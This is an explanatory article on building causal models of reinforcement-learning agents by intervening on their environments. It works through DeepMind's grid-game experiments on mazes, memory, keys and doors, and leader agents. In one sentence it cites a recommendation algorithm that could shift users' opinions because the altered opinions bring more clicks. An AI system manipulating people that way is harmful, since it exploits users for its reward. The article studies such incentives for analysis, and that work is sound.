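# Causal models of agent behavior built from changes to the environment

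## Agents, environments and causal experiments

Causal analysis of agent behavior is a method for finding out why an agent acts as it does. An experimenter alters something in the agent's environment, records how its choices change, and uses the records to build a causal model of what drives those choices. This does not require access to the agent's inner workings. "Agent" here loosely means any system that receives observations and responds with actions, though some researchers reserve the word for systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions had different effects. Most of the agents studied this way are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward.

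Watching an agent is sometimes not enough to tell which rule it follows, so the experimenter has to change its environment. In a simple grid game, a reward pill lies on the left or right side of a room, and the round ends when the agent reaches either side. The floor is green whenever the pill is on the left and yellow whenever it is on the right, both in training and in every round observed. The agent always goes to the pill. It may be following the pill, or it may have learned to go left on green and right on yellow, regardless of where the pill is. Both rules produce the same action in all of these rounds, so observing more of them doesn't help. The experimenter can distinguish the rules by placing the pill on the right of a room with a green floor, where an agent that follows the pill goes right and one that follows the color goes left. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal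 Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe reliance on features that happen to accompany the reward as very common, and they built a version of this game with grass and sand floors in a T-shaped maze.

### The loop

Four quantities change as the game runs. The world state $w_t$ is everything about the environment at time step $t$: where the pill lies, what color the floor is, where the agent stands. The observation $o_t$ is the part of this that reaches the agent, often only a few tiles around it. The agent's memory is $m_t$ and its action is $a_t$. Déletang and colleagues write the loop as four conditional probabilities:

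$$w_t \sim P(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad o_t \sim P(o_t \mid w_t)$$

$$m_t \sim P(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad a_t \sim P(a_t \mid m_t)$$

The previous world state and the previous action produce a new world state, which produces an observation $o_t$. The agent combines this observation with its old memory to form a new memory, which produces an action $a_t$ that changes the world again. The world and the agent affect each other only through $o_t$ and $a_t$.

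The agents in that study are recurrent networks. Three convolutional layers process the picture of the grid, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer of 128 units combines the result with its activations from the previous step. These carried-over activations are the agent's latent state, the internal vector in which it summarises what it has observed so far. A final layer turns this summary into probabilities over the moves. The policy is the whole rule from observations to actions, given by the second line of the equations. Once training ends and the parameters are fixed, the policy is frozen, but its latent state still changes at every step.

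A world model is more specific than a latent state because it represents how the environment changes and how it responds to actions. An LSTM's latent state might hold useful information, such as the fact that the floor was green at the start, but nothing the agent could use to work out where a step to the left would take it.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To reason about the puzzle, the experimenter needs a model much smaller than the loop. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by four ingredients: background variables that come from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the puzzle, four equations are enough:

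$$C = U_C \qquad R = f_R(C) \qquad F = f_F(C) \qquad T = f_T(R, F, U_T)$$

$C$ is the coin flip that picks the level, $R$ is the side the pill is on, $F$ is the floor color and $T$ is the side the agent ends up on. $U_C$ and $U_T$ represent the randomness. The function $f_T$ is unknown, and it could depend on $R$, on $F$, or on both. Watching the agent cannot show which, because $C$ is a confounder, a common cause that makes the pill's side and the floor color vary together although neither causes the other.

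We can solve this by overriding one of the equations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which the operation $do(X = x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. In the puzzle, $do(R = \text{left})$ deletes $R = f_R(C)$ and puts the pill on the left whatever the coin shows. The floor color still depends on the coin, so the floor is yellow in half of the rounds. An agent that follows the pill now goes left every time, so $P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left})) = 1$. For an agent that follows the color, this probability is 1/2. The ordinary conditional probability $P(T = \text{left} \mid R = \text{left})$ is 1 for both agents.

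An experimenter can also replace a function with another function instead of a constant, for instance by using a fresh coin toss to decide where the pill goes. Everitt and colleagues call this a soft intervention. Either way, the argument relies on the remaining equations staying the same, an assumption that Bareinboim and colleagues build into their definition. This is one good reason to experiment on a frozen policy, since an agent that kept learning might change $f_T$ in response to the experiment.

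We can ask three kinds of question about the puzzle, and together they form what Bareinboim and colleagues call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Kind of question | Form | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | $P(T \mid R)$ | When the pill is on the left, how often does the agent go left? |
| Interventional | $P(T \mid do(R))$ | If the experimenter puts the pill on the left regardless of the floor, how often does the agent go left? |
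| Counterfactual | $P(T_{R=\text{right}} \mid R = \text{left}, T = \text{left})$ | The pill was on the left and the agent went left. Would it have gone left in that same round had the pill been on the right? |

According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions usually concern the future and counterfactual questions concern something that has already happened. A model that can answer the questions in one row of the table can also answer those in the rows above it. However, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data of one kind are almost always insufficient to answer questions in the rows below, and collecting more of the same data does not help. The puzzle is an extreme case because the pill and the color match in every recorded round.

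The difference between interventional and counterfactual questions is easier to miss. Suppose two agents each act on an internal toss of a fair coin. The first goes left on heads and right on tails, wherever the pill is. The second goes to the pill on heads and away from it on tails. Both agents go left half the time wherever the pill is placed, so every interventional probability is the same for the two. But consider a round in which the pill was on the left and the agent went left. If the pill had been on the right and the toss had been the same, the first agent would still have gone left, while the second would have gone right, so their counterfactuals differ.

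In medicine, experiments usually can't answer such a question. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that nobody can take patients who received a drug and re-run the trial on them without it. With a simulated agent, a re-run is possible. Déletang and colleagues rewrite the loop so that all of its randomness comes from a single seed, and the same seed reproduces the same run exactly. The experimenter can rewind a round, keep the seed, move the pill and let the agent play on. This isn't possible for an agent that acts in the physical world without a realistic simulation, or for a proprietary system that outsiders can use only in limited ways.

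### Where an intervention enters the loop

An environment-level intervention changes the agent's surroundings, observations, position or task and leaves its parameters and internal states untouched. Most such interventions change $w_t$ directly, as when the experimenter moves the pill, repaints the floor or pushes the agent to another tile. Some change $o_t$, as when the agent receives an edited image with a yellow floor while the floor in the game stays green. Others change the rule that produces $w_t$, for example by making the floor slippery so that the same action has a different result. Forcing an action $a_t$ also leaves memory and parameters untouched, so it belongs with these external changes.

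An internal intervention directly changes the latent state $m_t$, or activations inside the network between observation and action. For example, while the agent stands on a green floor, the experimenter might replace its LSTM activations with those from a round on a yellow floor. Déletang and colleagues manipulate only the environment and behavior, but note that one could also intervene directly on internal states.

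Repainting the floor also changes the latent state, but only through the observation $o_t$. An external change can therefore only put the memory into states that some sequence of observations would produce. A direct edit to the memory can isolate an internal quantity that no change to the environment would isolate. It can also create a state that the agent would never reach by itself, and the resulting behavior may then reveal little about how the agent normally works.

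### Origins in cybernetics and causal inference

The distinction between studying a system's behavior and studying its internals predates these agents. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) distinguished "behavioristic" study, which examines an object's output and how it relates to input, from "functional" study, which mainly examines the object's internal organization. They claimed that behavioristic study applies uniformly to machines and living things. The essay grew out of Norbert Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics.

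In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a procedure for studying a system from the outside. An engineer receives a sealed box, applies voltages to its input terminals and tries to deduce its contents from the outputs. Ashby considered a psychologist studying a rat in a maze to be in the same position. The experimenter keeps a protocol, a dated list of input and output states, and looks for regularities in it. If nothing is known about the box, Ashby held, varying the inputs at random is as defensible as any other method. If the same input and state lead to different results, the experimenter should add variables to the list until the behavior becomes predictable, or settle for statistical regularity. Ashby also argued that anything learned from a black box can only be a re-coding of the protocol.

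Finding the right variables remains the hard part, although one such as floor color is easy to spot in a toy game. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an analyst to devise the right hypotheses and experiments, that this takes a lot of labor, and that they do not know how to automate it.

Researchers in cybernetics manipulated systems but had no formal account of how manipulations relate to statistical evidence. Pearl supplied much of that account from the 1990s on, with structural causal models and the do-operator. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a form of model suited to decisions, which Everitt and colleagues adopt. The decision variable in this model has no function until an agent selects one, called a policy, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model. Dawid was also skeptical of counterfactuals, arguing that no observation can verify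 them. This objection is much weaker only where a simulator can replay a round with the same seed.

### Three claims about a goal

If the experimenter repaints the floor and the agent changes sides, the experiment supports the conclusion that floor color affects the agent's choice. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agent "wants" green or "knows" about floor colors.

Everitt and colleagues define this weaker claim precisely. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if there is some intervention $do(X = x)$ and some setting of the background randomness under which the decision differs from what it would otherwise have been. By this definition, the second erratic agent responds to the pill, although its averages never change. An agent can respond to $X$ without observing it. In their example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from gender and high school. Race is not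 an input, but in the hypothetical cohort it influences which school a student attends, so a predictor that uses the school responds to race. They distinguish responding from a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to the variable. An incentive is a property of the task, and a particular trained agent may have learned to behave differently.

Saying that an agent pursues a feature as a goal is a stronger claim than saying that it responds to the feature. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that the wording was vague. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful but not a clock, because a clock's orderly motion doesn't tend toward a final condition. An agent that turns left on green need not be seeking green, just as a driver who turns at a church need not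 be seeking the church. An agent may also influence a feature only as a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that could shift its users' opinions because the altered opinions bring more clicks.

Attributing a goal to an agent lets us predict its behavior in many changed situations. If its usual path is blocked, it should find another, and if the pill moves while the agent is walking, the agent should turn toward the new location. These adjustments are decent evidence of the goal, but their absence is weaker evidence against it, because some goal-directed acts are not corrected once they begin. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly to adjust to new information about the frog.

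A further claim is that the agent represents the feature internally, meaning that its latent state carries information about it. This can be true of a feature that doesn't affect behavior, since an LSTM may retain the floor color even if the layers after it don't use it. It can also be false of a feature that does affect the choice. For example, the grade predictor can respond to race while encoding only the school. Two agents with different internals can behave identically under every external test, and Ashby's limit then applies to both. Evidence about what the latent state holds has to come from looking inside the network, or from an argument that no agent without such a representation could have behaved that way.

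## Measuring what drives a trained agent's choices

The green-and-yellow puzzle is easy to solve because we already suspect the floor color. With a real trained network, the experimenter has to form a suspicion as well as test it. Déletang and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, describe a procedure for both. The experimenter starts by putting the trained agent, whose policy stays frozen throughout, in one or more test environments and probing it informally, for example by moving an object mid-run to see whether the agent reacts. This suggests a question and a few variables that might answer it. The experimenter then writes down a causal model of how those variables could affect one another, runs the agent many times in a simulator while setting some of the variables at random, and uses the counts to estimate the probabilities in the model. The experimenter can then use the model to answer the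 question and check the answer with a further experiment.

### Rewinding and branching a run

An experimenter can replay a simulated run exactly because a simulator normally has no true source of chance. It produces random-looking numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from the seed. If we write the seed as $\omega$, the four conditional probabilities of the agent's loop become four ordinary functions:

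$$w_t = f_W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = f_O(w_t, \omega)$$

$$m_t = f_M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = f_A(m_t, \omega)$$

These functions determine every later state from the starting world, the starting memory and $\omega$. The experimenter estimates probabilities by drawing many seeds and counting how often each outcome occurs.

Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*, which the company released with the study, stores each moment of a run as a "node" containing the complete state of the game, the agent's LSTM activations and the agent's current seed. Loading an old node rewinds the run to that moment. If the experimenter copies a node, edits the copy and lets the agent continue, the run branches. After an edit to the game, the debugger redraws the grid and computes a new observation, so the agent's next move can take the change into account.

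Suppose the agent has walked down a corridor to a junction and the pill is at the end of the left arm. The experimenter saves this node, moves the pill to the right arm in a copy, and runs both versions. The agent samples its moves from the probabilities its network produces, so two ordinary runs could differ by chance. These two branches share the same past and the same random numbers, so chance alone can't make them differ. The debugger derives each step's seed from the previous one regardless of what the agent does, which keeps the random numbers matched even after the branches separate. If the agent goes left in one branch and right in the other, the pill's position made the difference in that round.

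Finding out what an agent does on average requires less control. Researchers only need to set up the environment many times in chosen configurations, which works even if they cannot fix the agent's random numbers. The experiment with grass and sand uses this simpler method.

### The T-maze with grass and sand

The maze is a short corridor that ends in a junction with two arms. The pill is at the end of one arm, and the floor is either grass or sand. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A in mazes where the floor always matched the pill's side, and agent B in mazes where the floor and the pill's side were independent.

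The paper's text pairs sand with the left, but its table of results pairs sand with the right. The released code matches the table, because a sand floor puts the pill at the top of the map, which the accompanying notebook labels "right". Swapping the floor names would not change any comparison, so the inconsistency does not affect the conclusions. The account below follows the table and the code, with grass on the left and sand on the right.

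The causal model is the same as for the puzzle, with $R$ for the pill's side, $F$ for the floor and $T$ for the side where the agent ends up. We want to know $P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left}))$, and we can find it by comparing two ways of averaging over the floor. When we merely observe that the pill is on the left, the average is

$$P(T = \text{left} \mid R = \text{left}) = \sum_f P(T = \text{left} \mid F = f, R = \text{left}) \, P(F = f \mid R = \text{left})$$

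In agent A's mazes a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the last factor is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and the sum includes only what the agent does on grass. Under the intervention, the pill's side no longer carries any information about the floor, so the last factor becomes the floor's overall frequency:

$$P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left})) = \sum_f P(T = \text{left} \mid F = f, R = \text{left}) \, P(F = f)$$

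This is the adjustment formula. The first factor is the same in both equations because the intervention doesn't change how the agent responds to a given combination of floor and pill. If half the mazes have grass, the formula gives the same values as in the puzzle, 1 for a pill-follower and 1/2 for a floor-follower.

The formula requires the agent's behavior with the pill on the left and sand on the floor, a combination that never occurs in agent A's own mazes.

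| Floor and pill | Occurs in agent A's training? | Choice of an agent that follows the pill | Choice of an agent that follows the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, pill on left | Yes | Left | Left |
| Sand, pill on right | Yes | Right | Right |
| Grass, pill on right | No | Right | Left |
| Sand, pill on left | No | Left | Right |

The gap in the data is easy to overlook because of how Déletang and colleagues turn counts into probabilities. They use a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of probabilities for the outcomes as equally likely before any runs take place. If $n_t$ of $N$ runs end in outcome $t$ and there are $K$ possible outcomes, the estimate is

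$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{n_t + 1}{N + K}$$

With two outcomes, three successes in three runs give an estimate of 4/5 instead of 1, which is sensibly cautious when there are few runs. But with no runs, the estimate is 1/2. If an experimenter recorded a thousand ordinary runs in agent A's mazes and put the results into the adjustment formula, they would get about 1 for grass and exactly 1/2 for sand, which average to about 0.75. They would get the same result whether the agent followed the pill or the floor. The average could be mistaken for a measurement, but the sand estimate in it comes entirely from the prior.

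The only remedy is to build the missing mazes. Déletang and colleagues collected 1,000 rollouts, or complete runs, in which they set the floor and the pill's side at random, so that all four combinations occurred. The formula then gave these results:

| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $P(T = \text{left} \mid R = \text{left})$ | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| $P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left}))$ | 0.536 | 0.996 |

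The first row shows no difference between the agents. In the second row, agent B still went to the pill, while agent A found it only about half the time. Putting the pill on the right gave the same pattern. When the researchers set the floor instead, agent A almost always went to the side that floor had indicated in training, while agent B's choices split about evenly. So agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill.

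The agents may never have failed, even though the value is 0.996 rather than 1. A quarter of 1,000 rollouts is 250, and 250 successes in 250 runs would give an estimate of 251/252, which is 0.996. Similarly, the value of 0.536 could arise even if the pill had no influence on agent A. An agent that responded only to the floor would score roughly the share of grass floors in the sample, which could easily be a little over half.

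The experimenter can also skip the formula and perform the intervention. The notebook in Google DeepMind's release does this with 100 seeds per query: it moves the pill to the left, leaves the floor as the coin decided, runs the agent and counts where it ends up. Comparing this count with the formula's answer tests the causal model. For example, the coin might also change the brightness of the walls, and the agent might follow the pill only when brightness and floor match as they did in training. Setting the floor and the pill at random would then produce many mismatched mazes, while moving only the pill would produce none. The formula and the direct count would disagree, suggesting that the model lacks a variable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a missing variable may make no difference to this query.

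### Failing to reach the pill

In the T-maze, agents A and B walk to an arm equally competently and differ only in which arm they choose. In the second experiment, an agent has to walk to a pill in a square room. The results are harder to interpret because the agent may simply be unable to do the task. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A with the pill anywhere in the room and agent B with the pill only in the southern quadrant. They then tested both agents with the pill in each quadrant. Agent A did well in all four. Agent B collected the pill in 0.986 of runs when it was in the south but in only 0.230 of runs when it was in the north, with the east and west in between.

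The experiment revealed behavior that nobody would have predicted from watching agent B in its own training rooms. Agent B's goal may be to go south or to collect only southern pills, but the result is equally compatible with an agent that would go to any pill and doesn't know how to reach one in the north.

The network's design makes this second explanation plausible. The convolutional layers apply the same filters to every tile, so they can detect a pill anywhere in the room. The later layers have separate weights for each grid position, so the network has to learn from experience what a pill at each position implies for the next move. Agent B never saw a pill in the north during training, so it had no opportunity to learn to respond to one there.

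In Google DeepMind's released code, the room has a floor of six by six tiles, and each quadrant is a block of three by three. Agent B always starts in the north. When the pill is in the north too, it is at most four moves away, so distance cannot explain the failures. Some of the successes may be accidents. An agent that ignored the pill and stepped right or down at random, toward the southern quadrant, would walk over a pill in the north in about 16% of runs. This would rise to 25% if it took whichever direct route kept it in the north longest. So if the published figures come from the same layout, 0.230 is about what we would expect from an agent that doesn't respond to northern pills at all.

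Even this doesn't show why the agent fails to respond. An agent could ignore a northern pill because its network can't use the information, or because it is heading for the southern corner wherever the pill is. To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to record more than success or failure. If agent B goes to the same southern tile in every failed run and stays there, it is probably heading for a place. If it wanders or keeps bumping into a wall, it has more likely lost the ability to act sensibly. Removing the pill would also help, since an agent heading for a place should still go there.

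Success in a new situation is therefore more informative than failure. Agent A's success in all four quadrants is good evidence that it can find the pill and that it heads for the pill rather than for some part of the room. Agent B's failure in the north shows that it doesn't reliably go to the pill wherever it is, but many explanations for the failure remain possible. Experiments on agents that pursue a proxy in richer games try to avoid this ambiguity by using agents that remain skillful when pursuing the proxy no longer achieves the intended goal.

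### Choosing the variables

The experimenter describes the pill's position as north or south, but the agent may be responding to something else. In the released version of agent B's training rooms, the agent always starts in the top left and the pill is always in the bottom right, so every round begins with the pill below the agent and to its right. Moving the pill to the north often also puts it above the agent or to its left. Agent B may have learned only to move right and down toward a pill, in which case its failures have little to do with the quadrant itself. Its intermediate success in the east and west also fits this explanation, because reaching a pill there usually still requires moving in one of the two familiar directions. The experimenter could test this explanation by placing both agent and pill in the south, with the pill above the agent and to its left. A causal model whose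 only variables are the pill's quadrant and the agent's success cannot distinguish an effect of the quadrant from an effect of the pill's direction relative to the agent.

An outcome variable also discards information. In the T-maze, a run of up to 14 moves is reduced to "left" or "right". The notebook assigns "right" if the agent finishes in the top two rows of the maze and "left" otherwise, so an agent that never left the corridor would count as having gone left. This is harmless as long as agents walk straight to one end, which takes five moves, but an intervention can put an agent in a situation where it doesn't go straight to either end.

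A related problem is that when the notebook moves the pill, the tile that ends the round moves with it, and the old location becomes ordinary floor. An agent that follows the floor to the empty arm can then keep walking for the rest of its moves, and the notebook records only its final position. Suppose the agent goes to the empty arm first, finds nothing, turns round and collects the pill. Judging by its final position, it would seem to have followed the pill, although its first choice followed the floor. Recording the first arm the agent enters would answer the original question better. Recording both the first and final arms would show whether the agent corrects itself, which would help show whether it is looking for the pill at all.

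It can also be hard to change one variable and nothing else. Google DeepMind's notebook repaints the floor by replacing five tiles at fixed positions, but agent A's version of the maze has a sixth floor tile at the empty end, which keeps its old type. A maze that the causal model describes as "grass" therefore contains one tile of sand, an arrangement that agent A never saw in training. The odd tile probably doesn't matter much to an agent that follows the floor as strongly as this one does. But while $do(F = \text{grass})$ sets the floor type exactly in the model, the code that carries it out may not, so the experimenter should check what the agent receives as its observation after each change.

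These problems are all manageable in the T-maze because almost nothing but the floor and the pill varies from one maze to another, which leaves few possible explanations. In a three-dimensional game or on a website, hundreds of features vary together. The experimenter might move the right object without noticing that its shadow, its distance from the agent and the number of objects on screen also change. The experiment would correctly show that the change as a whole affects the agent's behavior, but the experimenter could still attribute the effect to the wrong feature.

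### Uncertainty, labor and larger agents

Déletang and colleagues report their probabilities as single numbers, without ranges. They could have derived ranges from the same calculation, because a flat Dirichlet prior and the counts give a distribution over the unknown probability, and the published estimate is its mean. If an agent succeeds in 250 of 250 runs, for example, the probability that its true success rate is below $x$ is $x^{251}$, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is above 0.988. The main contrasts in both experiments, 0.536 against 0.996 and 0.230 against 0.986, are too large to be due to chance in the sampled runs. But with 100 runs, as in the released notebook, an estimate near one half is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the experimenter couldn't distinguish an agent that ignores the pill from one that the pill influences slightly.

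These ranges would cover only the uncertainty in estimating one trained network's behavior from the runs. Training starts from random parameters and involves random experience, so a second network trained in agent A's mazes might learn to follow the pill, or some mixture of pill and floor. The release contains one set of trained parameters for each agent in these experiments, which is enough to show that a network can learn to follow the floor, but not how often this training produces such a network. Measuring that would require training many networks in the same mazes and running the test on each.

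The other major drawback is the work of finding the right hypothesis, which Déletang and colleagues concede they cannot automate. They argue that this work is justified because observation would not have answered any of the six questions they studied, which include questions about memory, causal pathways and which of two agents influences the other. Each required experiments with carefully chosen manipulations. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rather just watch the agent for longer, but the experimenter may still never think of the feature that really drives the behavior. Randomly varying everything the simulator can change would catch some of these oversights, though only for features that somebody has built into the simulator as separate things.

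*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) describes a causal model of the agent as the gold standard for a faithful explanation, because interventions can test its accuracy. It adds that this may be the hardest kind of explanation to achieve. The grid experiments reach that standard for very small systems. The agents date from 2021 and have four possible moves on maps of a few dozen tiles, and the released debugger works only with this family of grid games. No published study seems to apply the full procedure to a much larger agent. Programmers who build coding agents on language models now have interactive debuggers for stepping through a run, but they use them to find faults, not to estimate causal probabilities over many runs.

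The adjustment formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the same mathematics would work for a larger agent, but it would require far more runs. Two variables with two values each give four combinations, and 1,000 rollouts provide about 250 runs of each. Ten such variables give 1,024 combinations, so the same coverage would take 256,000 runs. A computer can finish these quickly in a grid game, but for an agent that spends an hour on each task they would take 29 years of running time. An experimenter could use far fewer runs by assuming that most of the variables don't interact, but might then miss an agent that follows one feature only when another is present.

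## Finding memory, pathways and direction of influence

Moving the pill in the T-maze tests one arrow of a causal graph, from the pill's side to the side where the agent ends up. Explaining how an agent reaches a decision usually takes several arrows. An experimenter can find them by setting one variable, seeing which later variables change, and then holding one of those fixed to see whether the effect remains. Déletang and colleagues did this in several more small games. In one of them, sound measurements combined to give a misleading number.

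### Memory in the network or in the corridor

In the floor-memory game, an agent starts in a wide corridor next to a tile of grass or sand. Grass means the pill is at the left end of the junction ahead, and sand means it is at the right end. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn. An agent that always turns the correct way may remember the cue in its network, but its position could store the information instead. For example, the agent could walk to the left wall as soon as it sees grass, follow that wall, and turn left at the end because the wall is on its left.

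We can write this as a graph with three variables: the cue $F$, the side of the corridor $S$ that the agent walks along, and the end $T$ that it reaches. An agent that uses its position has only the chain $F \to S \to T$. An agent that remembers the cue also has a direct arrow $F \to T$. Watching the agent doesn't reveal the extra arrow, because cue and side almost always agree. Déletang and colleagues therefore let the agent take three steps and then pushed it to the opposite wall, which cuts the arrow from $F$ to $S$. They compared an agent with an LSTM layer to one without a memory layer.

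| Query | With LSTM | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| $P(T = \text{left} \mid F = \text{grass})$ | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| $P(T = \text{left} \mid do(S = \text{right}), F = \text{grass})$ | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| $P(T = \text{right} \mid F = \text{sand})$ | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| $P(T = \text{right} \mid do(S = \text{left}), F = \text{sand})$ | 0.996 | 0.004 |

After the push, the agent with the LSTM crossed back and collected the pill. The other agent followed whichever wall it was now next to and went to the wrong end.

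Since the second agent cannot remember anything, its failure mainly confirms that the test works. Testing an agent that has an LSTM but might not use it for this purpose would be more interesting. If that agent failed, the push itself might have confused it, because it had never before stood at the right wall after seeing grass. As a control, the experimenter could push the agent a tile or two along the wall it was already following. If any push confuses the agent, it should fail there too.

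The value of 0.107 is a little odd, because an agent without memory must behave the same way whenever it sees the same tiles, however it got there. When sand sent the agent to the right side, it finished on the left in about 2% of runs, but when the experimenters pushed it to the right side after grass, it finished on the left in about 11%. The most likely reason is that $S$ records only which half of the corridor the agent is in, and the push leaves it on tiles it wouldn't normally reach by walking.

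### A pathway through the key

In the key-door game, a reward lies behind a door that is open in some rounds and closed in others, and the agent needs a key to open a closed door. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors. It picks up the key almost every time when the door is closed and about half the time when the door is open. Agent B trained only with closed doors and always picks up the key. Déletang and colleagues wanted to know whether the door $D$ influences the reward $R$ through the agent's decision to take the key $K$ (the pathway $D \to K \to R$).

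Simple observation is misleading here. Agent A gets the reward in 0.974 of the rounds in which it takes the key and in 0.989 of those in which it doesn't, so the key looks useless. This happens because agent A skips the key almost only when the door is open, which makes the door a confounder. Interventions give a different picture:

$$P(R=1 \mid do(\text{key})) = 0.979 \qquad P(R=1 \mid do(\text{no key})) = 0.497$$

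$$P(\text{key} \mid do(\text{closed})) = 0.998 \qquad P(\text{key} \mid do(\text{open})) = 0.513$$

To measure the whole pathway, Déletang and colleagues chain the two links together. For each state of the door $d$, they calculate

$$f(d) = \sum_{k} P(R = 1 \mid do(K = k)) \, P(K = k \mid do(D = d))$$

For agent A this gives

$$f(\text{closed}) = 0.979 \times 0.998 + 0.497 \times 0.002 = 0.978$$

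$$f(\text{open}) = 0.979 \times 0.513 + 0.497 \times 0.487 = 0.744$$

The difference is 0.234 for agent A. For agent B it is 0.001, because agent B takes the key whatever the state of the door. The researchers conclude that agent A uses the pathway and agent B doesn't.

This conclusion is right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The effect is the product of two simpler differences, $(0.979 - 0.497) \times (0.998 - 0.513)$. The first is the benefit of having the key, averaged over open and closed doors, even though the key only matters when the door is closed.

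The other published figures let us undo the averaging. Agent A gets the reward in 0.960 of rounds with a closed door, 0.995 of rounds with an open one and 0.977 overall, so about half of the doors are closed. Solving for the four combinations of door and key gives these chances of reward, up to rounding:

| Door | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Open | 1.00 | 0.99 |

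We can now calculate an indirect effect that holds the door fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains the idea with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, we imagine withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug. In the game, we keep the door as it is and have the agent take the key as often as it would have with the door in the other state.

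Taking the key in 0.998 of rounds instead of 0.513 gains the agent practically nothing if the door stays open and about 0.47 ($0.96 \times 0.485$) if it stays closed. The reported 0.234 is the average of these two gains and applies to neither kind of door. It also depends on how often the designer closes the door. If nine doors in ten were closed, the formula would give about 0.42 for the same agent.

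Closing the door lowers agent A's chance of reward by only 0.035, from 0.995 to 0.960. If the agent kept its open-door habits, closing the door would lower the chance by about 0.50, but the agent takes the key more often when the door is closed, which raises the chance by about 0.47. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes how effects along different pathways combine in this way to give the total effect. Because the two effects almost cancel here, an experimenter who looked only at the total might think that agent A barely responds to the door.

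These calculations combine averages from different rounds, which isn't always valid. For example, a closed door might send the agent on a different route, and the route might affect both whether it walks over the key and whether it reaches the reward in time. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that in most settings a variable like the route makes average direct and indirect effects impossible to identify. In a simulator, the experimenter can largely avoid this problem by replaying individual rounds. They play a round with the door closed and note whether the agent takes the key, then rewind to the start, open the door, and force the same outcome for the key.

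The key-door results contain another estimate that reflects the prior but could be mistaken for a measurement. For agent B, $P(R = 1 \mid do(\text{no key}))$ is 0.334, well below agent A's 0.497. This difference may well come from a lack of data, rather than from agent B getting lost without a key even when the door is open. Agent B almost never goes without a key, and the published figures are consistent with a single open-door run without one. That run succeeded, and with a flat prior, one success gives an estimate of 2/3. Averaging this with roughly zero for closed doors gives about 0.33.

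The arrow $K \to R$ mostly describes the lock. The experiment reveals something about the agents through the arrow $D \to K$, since agent A changes its behavior depending on the door and agent B doesn't.

### Which agent leads

In the memory and key-door games, the cue comes before the turn, so the order of events determines the direction of the causal arrows. In the mimic game, a blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment, so timing doesn't show which one influences the other. One of them leads by choosing a direction at random, and the other copies it, except that 10% of the time it acts at random. The experimenter has to find out which agent is the leader.

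Records of the two agents' steps can't show which agent leads, however many records there are. If blue leads, the joint probability of the two steps is $P(B)P(R \mid B)$, where $B$ and $R$ are now the steps of the blue and red agents. If red leads, it is $P(R)P(B \mid R)$. Both expressions describe the same distribution, so someone who starts out thinking that either agent is equally likely to lead will still think so after seeing the records.

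The experimenter can break the tie by pushing the red agent to the left. If blue leads, it takes no notice and steps left about half the time. If red leads, blue usually follows. The published results imply estimates of about 0.504 and 0.893 for these two probabilities. Suppose blue steps left. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{blue leads} \mid do(R = \text{left}), B = \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.504}{0.5 \times 0.504 + 0.5 \times 0.893} = 0.361$$

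If blue steps right instead, the probabilities become 0.496 and 0.107, and the same calculation gives 0.823. A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match because a leader often steps the same way as the red agent by chance, whereas an imitator rarely steps the other way. Either result leaves considerable doubt after a single push. If blue matched all of ten pushes, the odds that red leads would rise to about 300 to 1.

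This only works if one of the two agents leads. If both follow a signal that the experimenter doesn't know about, pushing red would have no effect on blue, and the calculation would steadily favor the conclusion that blue leads. This would happen because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the graphs that the experimenter has thought of. Pushing blue as well would expose the mistake, because red wouldn't respond either.

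### What one agent would have done

The gated-room game has two identical rooms, each with a red pill and a green pill, and one of the two gates opens at random. An unfamiliar agent goes through the left gate and takes the red pill. The counterfactual question is whether it would have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened.

An experimenter with access to the agent and the simulator could rewind the round and open the other gate. Déletang and colleagues consider what to do with only a record of one round. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, measured how each behaved, and assumed that the unfamiliar agent was equally likely to be of either type.

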